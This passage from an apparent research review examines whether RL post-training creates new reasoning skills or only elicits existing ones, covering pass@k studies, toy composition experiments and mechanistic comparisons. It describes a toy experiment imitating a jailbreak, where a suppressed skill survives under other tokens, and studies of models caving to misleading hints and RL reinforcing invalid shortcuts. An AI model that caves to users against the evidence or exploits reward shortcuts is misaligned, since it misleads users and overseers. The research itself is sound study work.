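A model can get the right answer without sound reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64 percent chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. A base model that guesses well could therefore catch up with a post-trained model without being able to solve the problems.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and checked the solutions by hand for problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that seemed easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also found the same crossing curves in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. However, the programming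 comparisons started from models that already had some post-training, so they show the effect of adding RL to those models, not the effect of all post-training on a base model.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts a sample only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with an RL-trained version of it. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution several times.

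The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study. But on CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The gap was especially large for AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized them. The base model soon found correct solutions too on two easier benchmarks. The RL-trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues attributed this to the difference between Minerva's physics problems and the mathematics used in training.

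They also explain how rewarding the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and faulty reasoning 10 percent of the time. Sound solutions then usually score above the group average, so training makes them more common even though nothing checks the steps. But if a faulty shortcut reliably gives the right answer, RL reinforces the shortcut.

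These results weaken the claim that all the good reasoning was already in the base model, at least for hard competition problems, but they don't refute it. The main comparison covers one pair of models, each AIME has only 30 problems, and the judge makes mistakes. The hand checks are more trustworthy but cover only a few dozen problems. The two studies suggest that base models can often reason their way to an answer, but that pass@k overstates how often they do.

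### Longer training

Another objection is that the RL runs were too short. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier studies had stopped before real exploration could begin. Their method, ProRL, tries to keep a model exploring over a much longer run by training on several kinds of task, penalizing drift from a reference model, and periodically resetting that reference. They reported that their model learned new reasoning patterns.

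The most thorough sampling test of ProRL comes from a team that includes several of its developers. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) recorded which questions each model solved at least once, using 4,096 or 8,192 samples for most mathematics problems and up to 16,384 for logic puzzles. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model missed but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

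The gains and losses depended on the task. On one hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right on the first attempt 96 percent of the time, against 12 percent for the starting model, but both reached 100 percent within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL still led the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting puzzle, it scored 28 percent with one attempt, against the starting model's 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent.

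So models solved some new problems after long training, but they stopped solving a larger number. Chance could account for some of the 48 gains and some of the 175 losses, since a problem with a very low success rate may be solved in one round of sampling and not in the next. But chance doesn't easily explain why losses outnumbered gains in every model tested.

ProRL may also have stopped training too soon or sampled too few answers per problem. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL reached a plateau after 3,000 steps. Another 535 steps with 16 samples per problem left the model's mathematics score at about 62.0, while 107 steps with 512 samples per problem raised it to 62.6 in less time. More samples could help because a group of 512 has a 40 percent chance of including an answer the model gives once in a thousand attempts. But the improvement is small, and a better average score doesn't show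 that the model solves problems it couldn't solve before.

Cai and colleagues more directly targeted problems that the model always fails. They sampled each training problem 256 times to find the ones at or just beyond the model's limit. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these and then ran ordinary RL. Averaged over five starting models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed every time, 226 became solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell by only 188, so some problems that had been solved before training were not solved afterward.

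This is good evidence that post-training can extend the range of problems a model solves in practice, but weaker evidence that RL was responsible, since the teacher supplied solutions first. A few dozen examples also contain too little information to build much mathematical ability, so they may mainly have shown the model how to use skills it already had. Experiments on small models can separate these explanations better, because the experimenter decides which skills to leave out of pretraining.

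### Possible in principle and possible in practice

Strictly speaking, a base model can produce almost any answer, but so can a program that picks tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a program would produce a given 100-token solution on average once in 10⁵⁰⁰ tries.

The debate is therefore about how many samples to allow. Yue and colleagues regard 128 to 1,024 as realistic, and Wu and colleagues drew up to 16 times as many. Neither number marks a natural boundary. A rare success is also useful only if someone can recognize it. A person with an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a program, can sample a thousand times and keep the answer that works, but someone who wants medical advice and gets a thousand different answers is not much better off than before.

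The danger of a hidden ability also depends on how easily an attacker can test the model's outputs. If a base model can write a working attack program once in 1,000 tries, an attacker who can test programs automatically can already get one. Post-training that raises the rate to 90 percent would only make this faster. For a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to test, the same improvement could make a previously useless model dangerous.

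### Models that use tools

Most of the studies above test problems that a model solves in a single response. A model that uses tools acts, sees the result and then decides what to do next, which gives it more chances to go wrong and more to learn from. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to this setting. Its measure, pass@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model may have to look up the director and then search for that person. Allowing more attempts can't replace the second search if each attempt is limited to one.

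They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions with a search tool, using RL for one version and SFT on expert demonstrations for another. They tested each model with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of search. On 100 questions that needed two linked searches, the starting model solved 77 at least once, the RL version 81 and the SFT version 73. With a single attempt, the starting model did slightly better than the RL version, at 36.3 percent against 33.5 percent. The RL version overtook it as the number of attempts grew, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics.

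Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the model could do, but the numbers are small. The RL version solved five questions that the base model missed and failed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22 percent of the time. On mathematics problems without tools, which the training did not cover, the same model gained three and lost three. The evidence for a difference between RL and SFT is stronger. The RL version solved nine linked-search questions that the SFT version missed, while the SFT version solved only one that the RL version missed.

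*KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, found larger effects. Databricks started with GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that already worked as an agent. It trained one version to search biomedical papers and write reports, and scored each report by how many required facts it contained. After three rounds of RL, the average score rose from 66.0 to 85.0. The trained model's better score out of two attempts also beat the starting model's best out of sixteen.

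If RL had only made the starting model's best reports more frequent, sixteen attempts should have closed much of the gap. The result is probably the best evidence here that RL can improve a model's best output as well as its average. But the measure is the best score among k attempts, and a report can score higher by including a few more facts, so a higher score isn't the same as solving a problem the starting model couldn't solve. Sixteen attempts is also a small number, given that base models in mathematics often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

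*KARL* also reports results on hard questions whose answers are spread over many web documents. Of the questions that GLM 4.5 Air failed in all 16 attempts, a version trained on this kind of task solved 37.2 percent at least once. Databricks had left these questions out of training, so the model didn't simply learn their answers. Some of the improvement could still be luck, because a model with a 5 percent success rate on a question has a 44 percent chance of failing 16 times in a row, and then a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 attempts. Measuring how much RL contributed would also require sampling the starting model a second time.

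### What sampling leaves open

On long tasks, it is especially hard to infer from pass@k how training changed the model. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the base model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently. It completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99 percent, the model completes the task 37 percent of the time. Pass@256 rises from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, though the model has learned no new kind of step.

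This model has a new ability if we judge by its outputs, but if we judge by its mechanisms, training may only have made it use old abilities more consistently. Zhai and colleagues say that RL expanded the set of questions the model can solve, and that it did so by reweighting strategies the starting model already had. These claims are compatible because the first is about outputs and the second is about how the model produces them. Similarly, a base model that catches up with the trained model in mathematics may be reaching its answers in a different way.

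The starting models also limit what these studies can show. ProRL began with a distilled model, Zhai and colleagues with one trained to follow instructions, and *KARL* with one that already used tools. Their results therefore show what RL adds to earlier post-training. None of them compares a purely pretrained model with the final model, so an ability that looks new after RL could still come from pretraining.

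Outside researchers can't run that comparison on the most capable systems, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the base models behind their leading products. Most published tests use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and fairly modest amounts of RL. Only the frontier developers could use sampling to check whether their much heavier RL goes beyond elicitation, as Lambert expects.

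## Experiments on small models whose skills are known in advance

Companies rarely publish the full text on which they pretrain a model. When Llama or Qwen solves a new kind of problem after RL, outsiders can't be sure that its pretraining text contained no similar problems. Some researchers therefore control which skills a model has before post-training. They write a skill into a network's weights, pretrain a small network on artificial text, or teach an existing model tasks they invented. If a skill they left out appears after post-training, post-training probably produced it.

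In these experiments, light supervised fine-tuning mostly leaves old skills in place and changes how the model uses them. RL can also combine skills into longer procedures, but usually only if the model already sometimes completes such procedures.

### Wrappers around old skills

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used two kinds of model. For the first, they wrote a short program that counts how often the letter *a* appears in a string, then used a tool called Tracr to turn the program into the weights of a three-layer transformer, without any training. For the second, they pretrained a network of about 3 million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar. Each string came with tokens that named a task, such as counting the *a*'s, and with the answer. They also controlled how often the counting tasks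 in pretraining concerned each letter. In one version, 99.9 percent concerned *a* and 0.1 percent concerned *b*. In another, 50 percent concerned *a* and 30 percent concerned *b*.

They then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count *b*'s. In some runs they used only strings in which the number of *b*'s exceeded the number of *a*'s by a fixed amount, such as one. A model could then answer correctly by counting *a*'s as before and adding that amount, a shortcut that fails on ordinary strings. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, as is common in fine-tuning.

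A model that took the shortcut still had the ability to count *a*'s, though it often seemed to have lost it. Jain and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. In most runs a probe could recover the number of *a*'s about as well as before fine-tuning. They used ordinary strings for this test, so the probe couldn't work backward from the number of *b*'s. They also deleted the neurons that most hindered the old task. When the learning rate had been low, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of *a*'s and made the model worse at its new task. They call a small, local addition of this kind, made by fine-tuning, a wrapper.

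Another experiment imitates a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. In pretraining, the model learned to count *a*'s in response to any of several tokens. The team then fine-tuned it to count *b*'s in response to just one of them. Afterwards, the model could no longer count *a*'s when given that token, but it still counted them perfectly when given any of the others, provided that pretraining had included enough questions about *b*. This is a clear case of regulation, because the model kept the skill, and fine-tuning changed only which tokens brought it out.

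The old skill also came back quickly with retraining. The model relearned to count *a*'s in 100 to 1,000 steps when questions about *b* had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 steps when they had been rare. A comparison model that had learned only to count *b*'s needed 4,500 steps, so relearning in the rare case took only about a third fewer steps.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on models that write short children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control model had never seen a story labelled as having a twist. After one of the fine-tuning methods, 12 percent of the stories had a twist, the same as for the control. Thirty steps of retraining raised this to 56 percent, compared with 31 percent for the control, but by 3,000 steps the control had caught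 up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only about 16 stories. The training loss is probably better evidence, since for the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

Fine-tuning did change the underlying skill under some conditions. With a higher learning rate and no rigged strings, the compiled model stopped attending to *a*'s. In the grammar-trained models, the probes recovered less about the old task when the learning rate was higher and questions about *b* had been rare in pretraining. Some models that had counted *b*'s badly also learned to count them properly. Fine-tuning therefore tends to produce a wrapper when a small adjustment to an old skill is enough to do well on the training data.

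Jain and colleagues cite two studies from about the same time, by Kotha and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues, that also found little change in the underlying capabilities. But Jain and colleagues' experiments cover only gentle supervised training, and none of their fine-tuning tasks required a model to combine two skills. Later RL experiments do require this, and their results fit the wrapper account less well.

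### Joining two known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent duplicate letters, and func_15 puts each letter in angle quotation marks. Applying func_16 to "aab" gives "ab", and applying func_15 to the result gives "«a»«b»".

They first taught all 25 functions to Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The model saw the definitions while it wrote worked examples, but the team removed the definitions before fine-tuning it on the correct examples, so it had to memorize what each function did. The team then split the functions into two groups, used RL to train the model to nest two functions from one group, and tested it on the other group. During RL, the model never practiced nesting the test functions or nesting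 more than two functions.

After RL on pairs, the model solved 64 percent of new pairs and 27 percent of problems with three nested functions. A version trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs did about as well. Accuracy on four nested functions rose from about 1 to 15 percent. RL on single functions alone raised accuracy on single functions to about 90 percent, but accuracy was still below 25 percent on pairs and near zero on deeper nesting.

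The new procedure was still far from perfect. If errors are independent, 64 percent accuracy on pairs implies 80 percent accuracy on each function. The model should then solve 51 percent of the three-function problems, but it solved just over half that many.

Researchers disagree about whether a base model catches up with its RL-trained version when both get many attempts, and repeated sampling here produced both results. On single functions and pairs, the starting model nearly caught up. On five nested functions, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that base models catch up in mathematics partly because the tests use problems they can already solve, so there is little need for RL to teach anything new.

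RL on pairs also changed the model's errors on three-function problems. Beforehand, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its responses. Afterward it never did, and its most common error was getting a single function wrong.

The skill even carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew its basics solved about 17 percent of the three-number puzzles. RL on nested string functions raised this to 35 percent without any RL on Countdown, while RL on single string functions raised it only to about 20 percent. A model that hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. RL seems to have taught a general habit of working through nested steps, but it did not teach the missing basics.

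This is good evidence for composition, although the skill may not be entirely new. Llama was probably trained on a lot of code, where nested functions are common, and it could already solve some of the pairs before RL. The strongest evidence for a new ability comes from the deeper problems, which it almost always failed at first.

Other studies also found that training on separate skills is not enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on two separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 percent, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared RL on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with RL on sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved performance on both tasks. Training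 on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences, especially those that mixed several operations.

He and colleagues explain this difference with a bound on the chance of failing a whole task:

P(failure) ≤ C · ε,

where ε is the error rate on single operations and C measures how poorly the single-operation training covers the situations that arise partway through a sequence. As long as the model has some chance of reaching the last step without a mistake, C is at least the number of steps. With a 1 percent error rate and 30 steps, the bound therefore permits a failure rate of at least 30 percent. It permits more if the sequences lead to situations that were rare in training.

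The order of the parts also affects how easily models learn to combine them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained with RL on Countdown could solve puzzles whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. The models learned balanced expressions such as (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) before deeply nested ones, and still had trouble with expressions nested on the right, such as 1 + (2 × (3 + 4)).

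### When RL has nothing to reward

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They used arithmetic with 11 numbers, each replaced by an arbitrary symbol so that a model couldn't rely on memorized sums. The model had to find either the result of several operations on a given starting number or the starting number that led to a given result. The team taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason forward from the start, backward from the result, or in either direction, and then trained it with RL on longer problems.

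The model's accuracy levelled off at about 60 percent with only forward reasoning and 50 percent with only backward reasoning. With both, it reached at least 95 percent. Before RL, the model chose between the methods at random, but within about 40 training steps it had learned which one suited each kind of problem. Most of the gain therefore came from regulation. The model also became more accurate within a method, but only when the RL problems were harder than the SFT problems.

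Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested composition by chaining problems, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. For one model, SFT included two-part chains, and RL greatly improved its results on chains of three to five parts. For another, SFT included only single problems, and RL on the same longer chains brought no improvement, even though the model had learned the separate skills. The researchers conclude that RL can extend composition but doesn't teach it from scratch. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the string-function experiment.

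The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, some of which their model could already solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five parts. If a model almost never completes such a chain, RL has almost no successes to reinforce.

### Qu's three regimes

Qu turns this explanation into a prediction based on the two measures introduced earlier: how often a base model produces a complete solution, and how reliably it carries out each part. Qu measures reliability by the model's success rate on the part it does worst, since one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

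A task is in the amplification regime if the model scores high on both the whole task and its parts, composition-limited if it scores high only on the parts, and acquisition-limited if it scores low on both. On a composition-limited task, RL may work if the model succeeds at least occasionally; otherwise the model needs examples of complete solutions, easier problems first, or rewards for intermediate steps. If a model solves the whole task but fails the tests of its parts, Qu recommends checking the measurements first, because the model may be using a different method or a memorized answer.

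Qu tested this on three small models with the two operations on digits described earlier, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Some versions learned only the first operation and others learned both. Some were then trained on 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. All went through the same RL, which rewarded only solutions with every step correct. The table gives the percentage of new sequences solved in one attempt, before and after RL.

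| Training before RL | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| First operation, 100 sequences | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| First operation, 300 sequences | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, 100 sequences | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both operations, 300 sequences | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

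The two Qwen models could perform both operations almost perfectly, but they solved no sequences before RL and none afterward. Gemma had also failed every test problem in 64 attempts each, yet RL raised its accuracy to almost 48 percent. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and these rare successes were apparently enough to get RL started. A tester who saw only Gemma's initial failure on the test problems would have wrongly predicted that RL would not help.

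The results support the first measure better than the second. Three models that learned only the first operation and then saw 300 sequences still failed almost every direct test of the second operation, though they used it correctly in some sequences. Qu's measures would class these models as acquisition-limited, but RL improved all three. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that testing the parts improves the prediction. Knowing the parts did matter for learning from examples, since 100 example sequences helped only models that already knew both operations.

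The examples can also be built from a model's own answers instead of coming from a stronger model. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small models solve easy problems, combined the solved problems using a fixed rule, and trained the models on the results. For example, the rule turns 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 into 1133 + 2244 = 3377. After this training, the models could solve a wider range of problems. A short round of it also helped RL on tasks where direct attempts rarely succeeded.

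The method depends heavily on how accurately the model solves each part of a task. In a maze task, a model that was right on 99.4 percent of single rooms averaged 80.9 percent on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms. A model that started at 79.9 percent on single rooms averaged 19.4 percent on the same mazes. The researchers supplied the rule for joining the answers, so the models did not discover how to combine them on their own.

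### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

Yuan, Krishnamurthy and Qu all started with public models, so they controlled the new tasks but not the original pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled both in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a transformer from scratch on chains of simple rewrites, where a rule might expand *b* into *dff* or contract *dff* back into *b*. In post-training, the model had to contract a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. For the harder problems, the shortest solution with the original rules was too long to fit.

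With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 3 of 16 problems that were one step too long, 1 of 16 that were two steps too long, and none of the 32 that were longer. After RL, the model could solve problems at all these levels within 16 attempts, although training never included problems with more than two extra steps.

The model did this by inventing shortcuts. If the rules turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*, it can contract *bae* to *a* in one step instead of two. The model first became more reliable at the original steps. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than the original steps after about 12,500. Later the model also learned to carry out independent contractions at the same time. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so it did not rule out invalid shortcuts. Because the researchers knew every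 rule, they could check the shortcuts, and most were valid.

Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts, produced many more invalid shortcuts. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the successes and five of the six failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the whole successful attempt, including the invalid step. GRPO also uses the failures, and because the step occurs in 83 percent of them but only 50 percent of the successes, GRPO makes it less likely. This may also help explain the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model reached only 15 percent on pairs with rejection fine-tuning, against 64 percent with RL.

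This is the best evidence here that RL can produce a procedure that was absent from pretraining. The shortcuts do more than reorder old steps, because the model does in one written step what used to take two. But they still build on pretraining, and their emergence depended on whether the model had already learned to organize simple steps into longer reductions. The researchers checked only the model's written steps, not its internal computation, so the result doesn't show whether RL built a new circuit.

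### How far the results apply to large models

Most of these results fit together if the outcome depends on how often the model succeeds before RL. When it succeeds often, RL mostly makes success more reliable, as in the mathematics studies. When it succeeds rarely, RL can build on those successes and extend them to harder problems. When it never succeeds, RL alone achieves nothing. But this explanation came after most of the experiments, and only Qu set out to test it.

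*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports that models of 4 to 32 billion parameters learned to compose programs during SFT, and that RL maintained this ability but did not extend it to longer combinations. A handful of examples was enough when the models could solve them only by composing programs, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. The SFT finding fits Qu's results, but the RL finding conflicts with the gains on longer problems that Yuan and Krishnamurthy both observed.

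*Composition-RL* (2026) gives some evidence from larger models and less artificial tasks. It joins two existing problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69 percent accuracy after RL on these pairs, compared with 40 percent after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78 and 58 percent. But models trained without pairs solved many of the chains too, so the gains may reflect greater reliability rather than a new ability.

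Toy experiments can show that a kind of change is possible, but they don't measure how common it is in large models. Their tasks are designed to be unfamiliar, whereas a large model has usually been trained on something similar to any ordinary task, so amplification should be more common in large models. The skills in toy experiments also have clear boundaries, while nobody has an agreed list of the parts of a mathematical proof or a laboratory procedure. Even with only two skills to look for, Qu's tests missed one. None of these experiments shows RL creating a basic skill from nothing, but they weren't designed to test whether much longer training could.

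These experiments still give a reason for caution in safety testing. Qu's Qwen2.5 model could do both operations but failed every test sequence in 64 attempts. After 100 examples and a short run of RL, it solved 31 percent on the first try. A model that fails a complete dangerous task may be similarly close to success if it can already do the separate steps. Testers could check this by giving the model a little training on complete solutions and measuring how much it improves.

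## Comparing the insides of models before and after post-training

Sampling tests and toy experiments mainly examine a model's outputs, but two models can produce the same answer through different internal mechanisms. Researchers can compare these mechanisms directly in open models whose weights are available from both before and after post-training. In several such comparisons, they found that the post-trained model relies on parts the base model already had. These comparisons cover few behaviours, though, and in some studies of fine-tuning, researchers found that the parts that matter for a task change a good deal.

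### What each method can prove

Activation patching tests whether a component helps to cause a behaviour. The experimenter runs a model on two prompts, such as a question with and without a misleading hint, and saves the activations. They then rerun the hinted prompt but replace one component's output with its output from the other run. If the model goes back to the right answer, the component carried at least part of the hint's effect. The test doesn't show when in training the component took on this role, and it can miss a component if another one does the same job.

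Weight copying, which puts the base model's weights for a component into the post-trained model, can help show when a change arose. A good experiment also includes a copy that changes the behaviour, to show that the method can detect a difference.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that translates a model's activations into a more readable form. On the standard view, single neurons often mix unrelated concepts. The autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths c, and then rebuilds x from the list:

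c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Mᵀc.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, which is the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty makes most features zero for any given text. People can often describe what the active ones respond to, such as computer code or the wording of a refusal. Comparing features before and after post-training can show that the model represents a text differently, but not that its behaviour depends on the difference.

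### Early findings and a correction

Early studies favoured the view that post-training changes when a model uses its abilities rather than the abilities themselves. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) studied entity tracking, which a model needs to say what is in box B after reading a passage that puts several objects in several boxes. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning strengthened a circuit that already existed. This fits the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in their toy models.

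In the same year, Lee and colleagues examined how DPO makes a model less toxic. They concluded that DPO leaves the neurons that promote toxic words in place and changes earlier layers so that these neurons are less active. On this account, the model can still produce abuse but uses that ability less.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, showed that this was only a small part of the explanation. Their team includes Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study. They looked at the blocks that process each position separately, where each neuron i adds a vector vᵢ to the model's activations, multiplied by a number mᵢ that depends on the text:

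output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

Here vᵢ is what a neuron contributes and mᵢ is how strongly it contributes. This is about the closest parallel in a language model to biologists' distinction between a gene's product and its regulation.

They trained four models with DPO and tested them on 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. They then picked the 256 neurons whose vectors were closest to a toxic direction and, in the original model, set these neurons to their average activations after DPO. If the earlier account were complete, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect. It reproduced 24 percent in GPT-2 Medium, the oldest and smallest of the four, 16.5 percent in Mistral 7B, and about 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

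DPO slightly shifted the activations of neurons throughout these blocks. Afterward, between 52 and 58 percent of the neurons pushed less toward toxic text and the rest pushed more, with a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons that pushed less, they reproduced between 85 and 121 percent of DPO's effect on toxicity scores. These figures are high partly because they left out all the neurons whose changes worked against the reduction.

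The corrected account still supports the view that post-training changes when a model uses its abilities, rather than the abilities themselves. The vectors vᵢ hardly changed direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between their values before and after DPO (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). DPO mainly changed how active the neurons were. But this change was spread across the network, so a developer can't find a handful of toxic neurons and delete them.

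### A circuit for following hints

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta and colleagues) follows a single circuit through successive stages of post-training. It uses four kinds of hint toward a wrong option: a user's suggestion, an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and a worked example with the wrong label. A model "caves" if it answers correctly without a hint but switches to the hinted option when given one.

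The team patched attention heads one at a time to find those that undid the most caving, then patched the best eight together. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, this undid 69 to 92 percent of the caving across the four kinds of hint. Patching eight random heads undid at most 8 percent. The heads also seem to be shared between kinds of hint. In two of the models, heads chosen without using one kind of hint still undid 60 to 98 percent of the caving that hint caused. The effect was spread across more heads in Qwen 2.5 14B, where patching the best eight undid only 44 percent.

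To test whether post-training had built these heads, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's weights for some of them into an aligned model. They copied reader heads as well as writers, which attend mostly to something other than the hinted letter but undo many of the switches when patched. This barely changed how often the models caved. The SFT version of Tülu 3 8B caved on 80 percent of the test questions before the copy and on 81 to 82 percent after it, and Gemma 2 2B's rate went from 100 percent to between 95 and 99 percent. Copying weights can change this behaviour, since copying the first 12 layers of the SFT model into the base model raised the base model's caving in chat format from 21 to 90 percent.

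Aligned models appear to cave more than base models mostly because of the prompt format, which is consistent with the heads coming from pretraining. Chat prompts contain markers for the user's and assistant's turns, and base models often can't answer correctly in that format, so they have few right answers to give up. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model caved, counting only questions that both versions answered correctly without the hint.

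| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, aligned | Chat format, base | Chat format, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.8 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 |

Alignment appears to make Llama follow hints more often when the prompts are in chat format, but less often when they are in plain text, where the base model follows hints on three questions in four. Several of the chat figures come from only 31 to 51 questions, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust any before-and-after comparison that uses only one format.

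Gupta and colleagues found that 50 training steps on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, were enough to make the Llama base model cave in chat format. It then caved on 86 to 94 percent of the test questions, compared with 80 percent for the full SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the original eight heads undid 54 to 73 percent of the new caving. So the short training run mostly activated heads that already existed, and the model caved without being trained to agree with users.

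Some of this happened without any post-training. Adding eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question raised the base model's caving from 22 to 69 percent on one set of questions. In a separate test, the team removed the chat roles from the same eight texts, and the model did not cave on any of the questions it answered correctly in both formats. The dialogue examples seem to make the model act as an assistant in a conversation, which brings the heads into use.

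### What the RL stage changed

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a hint raised the probability of the hinted option in the DPO checkpoints and final RL versions of Tülu 3 (two sizes) and OLMo 2 (three sizes). The effect was larger in the RL version in 12 of 13 tests, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The training recipe also matters, since Meta's own assistant, which starts from the same base model as Tülu 3 8B, responded to hints about 15 points less than the final Tülu model.

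To find out what had changed, the team ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the readers. They measured the share of the difference that this moved:

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own),

where S is the effect of the hint and the donor is the checkpoint that supplied the patterns. Suppose a hint raises the wrong option's probability by 30 points in the DPO model and 36 in the RL model. If the DPO model reaches 34 points with the RL model's attention, M is about 0.67. For suggested answers, the swap moved 61 to 73 percent of the difference. It worked in both directions and in both the Tülu and OLMo models tested.

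These layers already influenced hint-following before post-training. In the Llama base model, gradually increasing these layers' attention to the hint from zero to four times its normal strength raised the hint's effect from 5 to 23 points. Regulation is therefore the most natural reading of the RL result, since RL seems to have strengthened a connection the base model already used.

Another reading is possible. The team also swapped the heads' values, which determine the information each head collects, and expected this to have little effect. The swap moved 21 to 28 percent of the difference in OLMo, but 33 to 38 percent in Tülu. RL had therefore changed some of the information that Tülu's heads carried, as well as where they attended. The values depend on earlier layers, so RL may not have changed the heads themselves.

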